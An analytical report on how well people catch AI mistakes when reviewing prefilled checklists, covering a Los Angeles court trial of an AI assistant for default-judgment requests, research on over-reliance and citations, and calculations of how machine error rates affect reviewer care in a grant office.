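The court's unaided review could be much better. Staff have about four minutes per case, and the average case file is 55 pages long. If the audit's 4% rate of defects that should have barred judgment is typical, up to about 1,200 of the requests staff review each year have such a defect. Debtors seldom point out these defects, because only 6% of defendants in the court's debt-collection cases respond.

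Just under half of the audited cases, 92 requests, were a random sample. Six of them had defects that should have barred judgment, but the court rejected none of the 92 on the grounds that the audit covered. Other courts may do worse, since the Rhode Center, the Stanford Law School group that works with the court on the project, considers Los Angeles a national leader for having staff check these requests at all.

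### What the assistant checks

The plaintiffs are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders and sue to collect them. The assistant covers seven requirements:

| Requirement | What the reviewer has to confirm |
| --- | --- |
| Request matches complaint | The creditor is not asking for more than the original complaint did |
| Agreement to debt | A contract or monthly statement shows that the debtor agreed to the debt |
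| Sworn declaration | Someone with personal knowledge of the records has signed under penalty of perjury |
| Charge-off balance | Sworn evidence supports the amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt |
| Last payment date | Sworn evidence supports the date, and the creditor sued within four years of it |
| Debtor's address | Sworn evidence supports the last known address |
| Chain of title | Sworn evidence supports the list of companies that have bought the debt since |

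The system converts the court filings to text and retrieves the four or ten pages that look most relevant to a requirement. GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, picks out quotes and tables from those pages. The software then searches for each quote in the original filings and discards any it cannot find. The model then gives its verdict, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the remaining quotes. The reviewer can click a citation to open its source page.

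These steps stop the model from inventing a quote, but the verdict can still be wrong. The model may misinterpret a genuine quote, or the system may not have retrieved the decisive page.

### The trial

Sixty-six law students took part in a four-hour session that began with 80 minutes of training, which the researchers designed with one of the court's attorneys. The researchers then randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant. Both groups had the same case files, printed guidance and online checklist. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with a limit of ten minutes per case.

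Law students working as research assistants made the answer key. Three of them judged each case separately, and the majority verdict became the answer. Their agreement before the vote ranged from 88% on the last payment date to 100% on the two easiest requirements, so a few of the participants' apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the key.

The results cover 204 case reviews in each group, or 1,428 verdicts on individual requirements. If all 66 students had finished 12 cases, there would have been 792 reviews in total instead of 408. Worledge and colleagues do not explain the difference. They compared the two groups case by case, so they may have left out reviews that had no counterpart in the other group.

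### Fewer mistakes, in less time

Students with the assistant were right about 94% of the time on the average requirement and students without it about 88%, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. They were also 25.9% faster, taking about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. Differences this large would hardly ever arise by chance if all the reviews were independent. The reviews are not quite independent, because each student reviewed several cases and a careless student could affect all of theirs, but both results are strong enough that they would probably hold after correcting for this.

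At 37 seconds per requirement, the aided students would take about 4.3 minutes to check seven requirements, compared with 5.8 minutes for the unaided students. That is still slightly longer than the court's attorneys take now. If the court adopted the assistant, it might get more careful reviews but not faster ones.

The next table shows how well each group identified defects. Recall is the share of defects that the students rejected, and precision is the share of their rejections that were correct.

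| Requirement | Defects | Recall without AI | Recall with AI | Precision without AI | Precision with AI | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last payment date | 32 | 91% | 97% | 41% | 57% | 34% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 68% | 63% | 34% | 57% | 31% |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 61% | 94% | 46% | 49% | 24% |
| Charge-off balance | 14 | 79% | 86% | 30% | 57% | 30% |
| Chain of title | 6 | 50% | 50% | 12% | 21% | 18% |
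| Agreement to debt | 0 | – | – | – | – | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | – | – | – | – | 30% |

Students saved the most time on requirements where they had to search many pages for a particular fact. The savings on the chain of title and the agreement to debt could be due to chance.

Precision was low in both groups, which means that students often rejected sound items. Working back from the published rates gives the number of mistakes of each kind:

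| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defects accepted | 22 | 14 |
| Sound items rejected | 145 | 77 |
| All mistakes | 167 | 91 |

The aided students made 76 fewer mistakes, and 68 of these were needless rejections. That is a real benefit, since each one would have delayed the creditor and given the court another round of review. But the main danger of a prefilled checklist is that defects get through, and the aided students let through eight fewer out of 89.

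Six of those eight came from a single requirement, that the request match the complaint. Worledge and colleagues attribute the change there to only one or two cases, which fits the published rates only if several students reviewed the same cases. Either way, the trial gives no firm evidence that the assistant helps people find more defects, and no sign that they find fewer overall.

### Over-reliance and the net benefit

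An aid can cause over-reliance and still do more good than harm. Based on the miss rates in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, alerts would reduce total misses as long as they were faulty in less than about 59% of cases. This assumes that the students' miss rates would stay the same however often the software failed.

The Default Assistant failed much less often. Its published accuracy implies that about 106 of its 1,428 recommendations were wrong. Worledge and colleagues measured over-reliance by counting the wrong recommendations that aided students accepted on items that unaided students had judged correctly. They found such cases on most requirements, but only a few on each, and report that aided students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The correct recommendations prevented more mistakes than the wrong ones caused, for a net reduction of 76.

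However, a student who accepted every recommendation without reading anything would have made 106 mistakes, 61 fewer than the unaided students. So most of the gain in accuracy required no human checking. The aided students made 91 mistakes, but the researchers did not show that this further improvement was more than chance. The aided students did slightly worse than the assistant alone at judging whether the request matched the complaint.

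Students also rejected correct recommendations. They caught more than half of the 106 wrong ones, so at most 52 of their 91 mistakes came from accepting bad advice. At least 39 must have come from overruling good advice.

The analysis does not separate wrongly cleared items from false alarms, and the difference matters a great deal to the debtor. If most of the assistant's mistakes were false alarms, students could have caught most of its mistakes while accepting nearly every item it wrongly cleared. The catch rate for wrongly cleared items could therefore be high or low, but no more than 14 of them got past the students, because the aided students missed only 14 defects in total.

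### How much depends on a few cases

*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, an earlier version of the paper by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, analysed the same trial with 217 reviews per group. For the later version, the researchers removed some cases, mostly because fewer than three people had labelled them independently. The main results hardly changed. The accuracy gain was 4.9 percentage points in the earlier version and 5.3 in the later one, and the time saving was 25.9% in both.

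The results for defects were less stable. On the charge-off balance, the two versions point in opposite directions:

| Version | Defects | Found without AI | Found with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | 17 | 14 (82%) | 13 (76%) |
| Later | 14 | 11 (79%) | 12 (86%) |

Three fewer defects turned a small loss into a small gain, so we can't tell from either version whether the assistant helps people notice a wrong balance. For the debtor's address, recall was lower with the assistant in both versions, but only by one or two defects.

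Two requirements had no defects in the later version, so someone who accepted everything would have scored 100% on them. The students' drop from 17 mistakes to seven on these requirements came entirely from fewer needless rejections. The chain of title had only six defects, and both groups missed half of them. This is worrying because a creditor who cannot prove that it owns the debt should not get a judgment.

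The time limit introduced another distortion. When a student ran out of time, the software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. Most requirements were satisfied, so this default was usually correct, but it counted as a miss if the item was defective. The slower group probably ran out of time more often, which would have raised its accuracy and lowered its recall. The unaided students used less than six of their ten minutes on average, so the effect may be small, but the researchers do not report how many items it affected.

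Some accounts present the trial's best results as typical. Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) cites preliminary evaluations in which AI support cut errors by 53% and time by 33%. These match the earlier version's figures for two separate requirements, the charge-off balance and the last payment date. Across all seven requirements, that version implies that AI support cut errors by about 40% and time by 26%. Schwartz cites the averages instead.

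### Students with a checklist and a court without one

The unaided students were much stricter than the court. They rejected eight of the 11 reviews in which a defect should have barred judgment, and the aided students rejected nine. The court had granted judgment in all of those cases, but the comparison is unfair to the court because the audit covered only granted cases. Even in the random sample of requests, though, the court had rejected none of the six with such a defect.

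Perhaps most of the potential improvement comes from giving reviewers an explicit checklist and enough time. Worledge and colleagues point out that the court's standard procedure has no checklist and that adding one may improve accuracy. A court could do this without any AI. Part of the gap may also reflect different standards, because the researchers wrote detailed guidelines for the audit and the court's attorneys may have deliberately overlooked some discrepancies.

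The researchers expect that with only four minutes per case, unaided reviewers would miss more defects and the assistant would help more. That seems plausible for a fact buried on page 40. But aided reviewers would also have less time to open the citations, so they might accept more of the assistant's mistakes.

Experience could also change the result in either direction. The students had never reviewed this kind of case, whereas court staff often have months of practice and feedback from judges. Experienced reviewers probably gain less from a tool that finds the right page, but they may be better at recognizing when it has found the wrong one. Students are a reasonable stand-in, though, because the court is considering giving this work to clerks, who are often recent law graduates.

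A single session also cannot show what happens once the assistant becomes routine. After several weeks of mostly correct recommendations, reviewers may stop opening the citations, or they may learn which requirements the assistant handles badly and check those more carefully.

### Do citations reduce over-reliance?

Worledge and colleagues gave the assistant citations because they expected people to rely on it less blindly if its answers were easy to check. The theory comes from Fok and Weld (2023), who argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the person verify the answer. In their example, an AI reports that a maze has a way out and draws the route. Anyone can check that the route doesn't cross a wall in far less time than it takes to solve the maze.

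An explanation of how the AI reached its answer usually does not help people verify that answer. A model may highlight the phrases that led it to call a film review positive, but a review can contain positive phrases and still be negative overall. Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. On the five where explanations made verification possible, people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This also happened on three of the other 24, but on those three people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks already knowing the results.

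Even in the maze, checking the AI's route can prove that there is a way out, but not that there is none. If the route crosses a wall, it is wrong, but another route may still work. Similarly, a quote from a court filing can confirm that the debtor's last payment was in December 2022, but no quote can confirm that a document is missing. To check that, the reviewer has to search the file.

For a grant office, the bigger problem is a passage quoted from the wrong document. If ReClaim cited the €1,323 in the supplier's quotation, the reviewer would see a real figure in a real file that matched the claim. A reviewer who noticed the heading "Quotation" would catch the mistake, but one who only compared the numbers would be more confident than before.

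### Evidence from other experiments

The Los Angeles trial cannot show whether the citations worked, because the aided group was given recommendations and citations together and no group saw recommendations alone. Other researchers have tested the two separately.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from an AI that was wrong half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three web pages, both, or neither.

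| What came with the wrong answer | Share of people who agreed with it |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% |
| Sources | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% |

Sources reduced over-reliance by ten percentage points, but most of that benefit disappeared when an explanation came with them. The Default Assistant also provides both sources and explanations, but its explanations are much shorter, and it highlights the exact quote, whereas people in the experiment had to search a web page. People agreed with about 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

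Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. People who opened a source next to a wrong answer were still right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. More careful participants may have been more likely to open sources, so the effect of reading one could be smaller than this difference.

People check more when the evidence is close at hand. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, summarises a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues in which participants could click to reveal two evidence passages. Of the participants, 64% opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. This favours the Default Assistant's design over ReClaim's, where the reviewer has to find the right file first. But participants in an experiment about evidence may be more diligent than officials with a daily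 quota, and reviewers who open a passage may still miss the problem.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a prefilled checklist. Participants checked fields that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as a study's location or main finding. About 30% of the entries were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI-written explanation.

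The group given three paragraphs worked faster than the group given the full article and was about as accurate. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them accepted more wrong entries. The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. They also found preliminary signs that the full article is safer for complicated fields. This makes sense, because three paragraphs can confirm a location but may leave out a qualification that changes the main finding.

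Several of the studies reviewed in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) found that explanations make people agree more with an AI whether or not it is right. The paper therefore proposes measuring whether an explanation helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, which user satisfaction does not show.

Citations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

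The physicians also rated whether each source supported the AI's answer. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The ratings may partly reflect doubts the physicians already had, because people in doubt are more likely to find a source persuasive. Still, we would expect this pattern if people treat a relevant-looking source as proof.

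The AI was right on 93% of questions where most raters thought a source supported its answer, and on only 66% of the rest, so trusting such a source was usually sensible. Citations therefore help reviewers reject unsupported answers, but they protect much less against wrong answers with plausible sources.

### The court study

In mid-2025, the Stanford team hoped to start a pilot by the end of the year, according to Stanford Law School's *Justice for All*. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Worledge and colleagues were still planning a year-long study with the court to examine the assistant's long-term effects, including whether staff come to rely on it too much or too little.

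Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* describes the project's new grant, which funds up to three years of testing the assistant and other tools in real court settings. Stanford Impact Labs' *Fortifying Families through Digital Access to Justice* describes the team as already piloting the assistant, but the team has not published any results from the court. The court is still revising its review criteria, so the version its staff use will probably differ from the one the students tested.

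## How the machine's error rate changes the reviewer's care

A more accurate machine makes fewer mistakes, but it also gives the reviewer less reason to look for them. If the reviewer's care fell far enough, an office that adopted a better machine could approve more defective claims than before. In *Another potential AI problem*, Crosman (2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about workers who overlook the mistakes of models that are usually right. Some evidence suggests that reviewers do become less careful, but usually not by enough to cancel out the machine's improvement.

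### How many errors survive

An error survives if the machine wrongly clears a defective item and the reviewer accepts it:

surviving errors = items × share defective × machine miss rate × (1 − catch rate)

If we count only the 35 or so fields per application that ReClaim's developers scored in their test, 80,000 applications contain 2.8 million items. If 2% of those items are defective, there are 56,000 defects, and a machine with a 5% miss rate wrongly clears 2,800 of them. If reviewers catch 80% of those, then 560 errors remain.

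Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, use the same formula for a single task. They write the chance of a correct result as 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)), where *p* is the chance that the AI makes a mistake and *q*(*e*) is the chance that the reviewer corrects it. In this version, the catch rate *q*(*e*) depends on the reviewer's effort *e*.

The reviewer's catch rate depends on the machine's miss rate, and the usual mistake is to treat the two as independent. An office might find that its reviewers detect 80% of defects when they work alone, and then assume they will detect 80% of whatever the machine misses. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes this kind of calculation for safety hazards. If a person spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 60%, together they miss 20% × 40%, or 8%. The paper acknowledges that the benefit depends on the two making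 largely unrelated mistakes. It is also about an AI that checks alongside the person, whereas a prefilled checklist gives the reviewer the machine's answer first.

The formula is correct whenever the catch rate is measured on items that this machine wrongly cleared, with reviewers working as they normally do. A catch rate measured any other way can be too high, either because reviewers check less carefully when the machine makes few errors or because the items that fool the machine also fool people.

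### Why reviewers might take less care

The argument that a better machine makes reviewers less careful runs as follows:

1. When the machine makes fewer mistakes, a check finds one less often, so reviewers have less to gain from checking.
2. People who do check are more likely to miss a mistake if mistakes are rare.
3. People monitor a system less closely when it is reliable.
4. So reviewers catch a smaller share of the machine's mistakes as the machine improves.

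The first premise follows from the cost argument for not checking, and Yin and colleagues show how severe the problem can become. Suppose an office pays reviewers a bonus for every item they get right. On the earlier figures, with a 5% machine miss rate, each defect found costs about €1,040 in checking, so checking is worthwhile only if the bonus per item exceeds that amount. With a 1% miss rate, the bonus would have to exceed €5,200, and nearly all the money would go on items that the machine had already got right.

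Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate pay schemes, such as rewarding a high overall score or paying only for spot-checked items, don't solve this. If pay depends only on accuracy, the amount needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Wharton professors Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder*, an organisation might rationally choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

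These results assume that reviewers care only about money and effort, and that they know how often the AI is wrong. Real reviewers may want to get the case right for its own sake, and they may misjudge the AI's error rate. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate imperfect automation, and someone who does so will check more than the rewards justify.

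### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

Most of the evidence for the second premise comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first such experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. When they reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets, up from 7%.

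Trained professionals have the same problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners. In breast screening, about three or four women in every thousand have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Defects are rarer still among the items the hypothetical machine clears, at about one in a thousand.

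*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, so they became much readier to answer that nothing was there. Their ability to tell a target from its surroundings did not reliably change. A grant reviewer who rarely sees errors might therefore notice that an invoice looks slightly odd and let it pass.

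The effect may be smaller in an office than in a laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after each image whether they had been right, because this constantly reminded them how rare targets were. Grant reviewers seldom get such feedback. In some experiments without feedback, where people looked for road hazards or abnormal blood cells, they were not significantly more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare.

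Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people count more things as examples of a category when real examples become rare. Reviewers who rarely see a real defect might similarly start to object to harmless differences in how two documents write an address. That would delay households, but it would not let more defects through.

The size of the average effect is also uncertain. The smallest studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can happen when unimpressive results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects because studies did not report enough data for the rest. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2–5% of images, so they provide little evidence about a rate of one in a thousand.

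Boredom may be part of the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce such misses, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also caused more false alarms.

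### Monitoring a reliable machine

In a 1993 study, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people monitoring the constant kind were much worse at noticing failures, but only when they had other tasks to do. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures very well with both kinds.

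This experiment compared machines whose reliability stayed constant with machines whose reliability changed over time. It is often cited as evidence that people trust reliable machines too much, but that is a slightly different question. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study that compared different levels of reliability. People detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the work by hand.

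*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful figures. Participants decided whether an image of ten scattered letters contained a perfect T among L-like shapes. A simulated AI drew a box around any letter it classified as a T. If the T represents a defect, an image with an unmarked T is a wrongly cleared item, and a box around an L is a false alarm. The researchers chose the AI's answers, so they could vary its accuracy without making its mistakes harder to see.

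In one experiment, 208 people worked with an AI that was right between 50% and 95% of the time. The table shows how three of the six groups handled its mistakes.

| AI accuracy | Share of unmarked Ts that people found | Share of false alarms that people noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 66% | 94% |
| 80% | 67% | 97% |
| 90% | 52% | 89% |

People could notice a false alarm just by looking at the letter inside the box. They noticed significantly fewer false alarms with the 95% accurate AI than with the 50% accurate one, so some people had probably stopped looking. People in a separate experiment without AI found about 74% of all Ts, a larger share than any of these groups found of the Ts the AI had left unmarked.

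People's care may depend on how accurate they think the AI is, as well as on its actual accuracy. Among people whose AI was right only half the time, those who overestimated it responded correctly to 67% of its mistakes, compared with 85% for those who judged its accuracy correctly. But missing the AI's mistakes could instead have led people to overestimate it. Across all six groups, 98 people underestimated the AI and 42 overestimated it.

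Later experiments in the same series gave weaker support. When every mistake was an unmarked T, the share that people found fell from 48% to 37% as the AI's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, but this difference could be due to chance. When two-thirds of the mistakes were unmarked Ts, the share fell from 46% to 26%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. In the last two experiments, accuracy had no clear effect on unmarked Ts, and in one of them people noticed more false alarms when the AI was more accurate.

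Instructions sometimes had a larger effect than accuracy. When Matzen and colleagues told participants that images without a T were the most important ones to get right, people working with the 70% accurate AI found 51% of unmarked Ts, compared with 28% under a general instruction to do their best. With the 90% accurate AI, the figures were 38% and 30%. A direct warning to watch for Ts that the AI had missed did not clearly help. Perhaps people search more thoroughly when they feel responsible for the answer than when they are looking for someone else's mistakes. If so, a grant office might do better to ask reviewers to confirm that a claim is sound than to ask them to watch for AI errors.

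### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested the argument on people doing their normal work. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths skills, so he could score every decision. Some recruiters had no AI, while others had one that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate, or always right. He told them which kind they had and let them practise with it first.

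Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI followed its advice more automatically and spent less time and effort on each application than those with the 75% accurate AI. Dell'Acqua also reports that recruiters with the more accurate AI made less accurate assessments, and concludes that an organisation may get better results from a worse AI.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues that this conclusion goes too far. By his reading of the results, the simple decisions about whom to interview were almost equally accurate in the three main groups:

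| AI assistance | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of recruiters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Worse AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The difference between the two AI groups was barely statistically significant, and only on a score that also counted recruiters' confidence. Collins doubts that it would replicate. He also points out that Dell'Acqua described the two AIs in slightly different words, which could have caused part of the effect.

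If the recruiters had always followed the better AI, they would have been right 85% of the time. They scored lower, so in at least one decision in ten they overruled the AI when it was right. Blind trust in the AI therefore cannot explain the shortfall, though a lack of effort may have made their own judgments worse.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found a similar pattern when people tried to tell whether statements were deceptive. People who saw the predictions of a 90% accurate model were right only 76% of the time, because they rejected so many of its correct predictions. A more accurate machine does not necessarily make people more likely to follow it. On a checklist, though, overruling a correct clearance creates a needless objection, which the formula leaves out because it counts only defects that get through.

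### Can a better machine leave more errors?

Suppose a new model cuts the machine miss rate from 5% to 1%. It wrongly clears 560 of the 56,000 defects, which is exactly how many survived when the old machine worked with reviewers who caught 80%. The total therefore cannot rise, even if reviewers stop catching anything. Smaller improvements leave more room for things to get worse:

| Machine miss rate | Wrongly cleared items | Surviving errors if reviewers catch 80% | Surviving errors if reviewers catch none | Catch rate at which 560 survive |
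| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2,800 | 560 | 2,800 | 80% |
| 4% | 2,240 | 448 | 2,240 | 75% |
| 2% | 1,120 | 224 | 1,120 | 50% |
| 1% | 560 | 112 | 560 | 0% |

A more accurate machine leaves more errors after review only if the reviewer's miss rate rises by a larger factor than the machine's error rate falls. If reviewers initially catch 80% of errors, their miss rate can rise at most fivefold, from 20% to 100%. If the machine's error rate falls by more than a factor of five, fewer errors will remain even if reviewers catch none.

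The worst case is a small improvement that makes careful reviewers stop checking. If a 4% miss rate persuaded everyone to accept cleared items unopened, surviving errors would rise from 560 to 2,240. Dell'Acqua's theoretical model allows for something like this. In it, a person either spends a fixed amount of effort finding the right answer or follows the machine, and follows it once its advice leaves little enough doubt. A more precise machine can then lead to worse decisions, because people rely on it in cases they would otherwise have got right. However, the model assumes that effort always produces the right answer, whereas catch rates in earlier experiments were well below 100%.

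When reviewers already catch few defects, less is lost if they become less careful. Reviewers who open one cleared item in ten, and notice 77% of the defects in the items they open, catch only about 8% of the defects the machine missed. In such an office, lowering the machine's miss rate from 5% to 4.6% would outweigh the loss even if reviewers stopped checking entirely.

In the experiments where the catch rate fell, it usually fell by too little to reverse the machine's gains. In Wolfe and colleagues' search task, people would miss 35 of the 500 targets in 1,000 images at the higher target rate, and three of the ten targets in the same number of images at the lower rate. The miss rate more than quadrupled, but total misses would fall because there were one-fiftieth as many targets.

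Matzen and colleagues' figures show the same thing for mistakes by an AI. In the lists where every mistake was an unmarked T, the number that both the AI and the participant missed fell by more than half:

| AI accuracy | Ts the AI missed | Share that people found | Ts that both missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 36 | 48% | about 19 |
| 80% | 24 | 43% | about 14 |
| 90% | 12 | 37% | about 8 |

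As the AI became more accurate, the number of its errors that people caught fell faster than the number it made. People found about 17 of the Ts that the least accurate AI had missed, but only about four of those that the most accurate one had missed. In the grant example, reviewers with the old machine catch 2,240 defects. With a machine miss rate of 1% and a reviewer catch rate of 50%, they catch 280, an eighth as many. If they still open just as many files, they open eight times as many for each defect they catch.

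Reviewers can also end up adding little to work that contains few errors. In the other Portuguese scheme, which gives grants to businesses, Marques and colleagues compared reviewers' summaries of applications with the AI's. The average similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.77 for 50 older applications summarised without AI and 0.99 for 11 recent ones summarised with its help. Measures of shared wording also rose, from below 0.35 to above 0.9. Marques and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool helps reviewers standardise their work. The higher scores also suggest that reviewers left the AI's text almost unchanged, which is a problem only if the text was wrong.

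All these calculations assume a fixed number of defects. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper about controlling AI output, gives an example in which that number changes. If AI helps applicants submit three times as many applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. More errors could therefore get through after an upgrade even if reviewers were as careful as before.

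### When the same items fool both

Even if reviewers take as much care as before, they may catch fewer of the machine's mistakes than their average skill suggests. Blurry scans are a likely cause, because a reviewer may also be unable to read a scan that the machine misread.

Suppose a tenth of the 56,000 defects are on blurry documents, and reviewers open every item. They find 80% of all defects on average, but both they and the machine do much better on clear documents than on blurry ones.

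| | Clear documents | Blurry documents | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defects | 50,400 | 5,600 | 56,000 |
| Machine miss rate | 2% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrongly cleared items | 1,008 | 1,792 | 2,800 |
| Share of these that reviewers catch | 85% | 35% | 53% |
| Surviving errors | 151 | 1,165 | 1,316 |

The machine still misses 5% of defects overall, but 1,316 errors remain after review instead of 560. Most of the wrongly cleared items are on blurry documents, where reviewers perform worst. An office that tested its reviewers on a random sample of defects would measure a catch rate of 80%, even though they catch only 53% of the machine's actual mistakes.

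Suppose a new model makes no mistakes on clear documents but is no better on blurry ones. The machine miss rate falls from 5% to 3.2%, and the catch rate falls from 53% to 35%, although no reviewer has become less careful. Surviving errors fall only from 1,316 to 1,165. A falling catch rate after an upgrade is therefore weak evidence of complacency, because the remaining mistakes may be harder to catch. Matzen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing which mistakes the AI made.

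*Errors in visual search* gives some support to the idea that people consistently miss certain items. It found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random but tend to miss the same faint ones repeatedly. A second look should therefore help more with a clear invoice that a tired reviewer misread than with a faded one.

However, people and machines don't always find the same things difficult. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) points out that what makes a task hard for people does not necessarily make it hard for an AI. The newer model that Hsu and colleagues tested on medical forms often failed to recognise a page with a drawing of a clock, which few human reviewers would do. A reviewer could catch mistakes like that at a higher rate than their average. Knowledge at Wharton recommends that organisations prefer an AI whose weaknesses are predictable, so that people know where to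 look.

A good language model's mistakes may be particularly hard to see because the output looks right. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested 36 people who oversaw an AI agent on programming tasks. The agent's work was correct, failed visibly, or had a silent defect. Participants who missed a silent defect were often very confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. Comparing only the name, date and amount on an invoice would be a similarly general check.

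An office might try to solve this by sending reviewers the items on which the model is least confident. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such items; the model had got 46 right and 76 wrong. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the model had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. The assistance did no measurable harm on the items that most needed human judgment, but it gave people little help with them.

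*Looks Fine to Me* and this study both show that people miss language models' mistakes. Neither varied how often the model was wrong, so they don't show that people miss more of these mistakes as the models improve.

### How false alarms affect trust

Machine errors can damage two kinds of trust. Psychologists such as Meyer, and Dixon and Wickens, call these compliance, which means acting on a machine's warnings, and reliance, which means assuming all is well when it gives none. In ReClaim, a reviewer complies by investigating an item labeled "Manual Check" and relies by leaving a "No Verification Needed" item unopened.

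According to research that Matzen and colleagues review, false alarms and misses each reduce both kinds of trust, but false alarms reduce compliance more. They describe an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which people did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system. People whose aid tended to miss problems watched the raw data themselves. Those whose aid gave many false alarms lost time evaluating each one, did worse at the tracking task and made more mistakes even when an alert was correct.

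Low compliance lets through defects that the machine flagged, and the surviving-error formula does not count these. With a 5% miss rate, the machine correctly flags 53,200 of the 56,000 defects. If needless flags have made reviewers impatient enough to dismiss 1% of the correct ones, another 532 defects get through, almost as many as the 560 that survive among items the machine wrongly cleared.

Some of ReClaim's reviewers lost confidence over what were mostly minor mistakes or false alarms. One possible explanation, from *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, is that people expect automation to be perfect and so react too strongly when it fails. Marques and colleagues warn that such reviewers may stop using the AI altogether. They recommend explaining clearly what the system can and cannot do, so that reviewers become more tolerant of small errors.

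More tolerance of the system's errors would help if it stopped reviewers from ignoring correct flags. But a reviewer who distrusts the system may also open more of the items it cleared, which takes time and catches defects that a trusting colleague would accept. Marques and colleagues do not report whether the disappointed reviewers ignored correct flags, opened more cleared items, or did both.

False alarms may even help keep people alert. When Matzen and colleagues' AI was 90% accurate, people found 26% of the Ts it failed to mark if a third of its mistakes were false alarms, and 44% if two-thirds were. This difference could be due to chance, but people were also significantly better at noticing false alarms when they were more common. ReClaim's emphasis on reducing false alarms may therefore have made reviewers more willing to act on the remaining flags but less inclined to question items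 the system cleared.

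## How to test whether reviewers catch the remaining errors

An office like ReClaim's could find out how often its reviewers catch the machine's mistakes, but it would need data that offices don't usually collect. Most of the usual figures look good even when reviewers accept everything.

### Measures that look good either way

ReClaim's 20.1% rise in productivity could have come from reviewers spending their time on the items that needed it, or from reviewers no longer opening documents, which would save even more time. The small fall in clarification requests fits either explanation, because reviewers who don't open an invoice won't have questions about it.

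Overpaid households don't appeal, so the appeal rate falls both when reviewers wrongly refuse fewer people and when they wrongly approve more. To interpret the drop in ReClaim's appeals, we would need to know whether reviewers approved a larger share of claims and how many of those approvals were correct.

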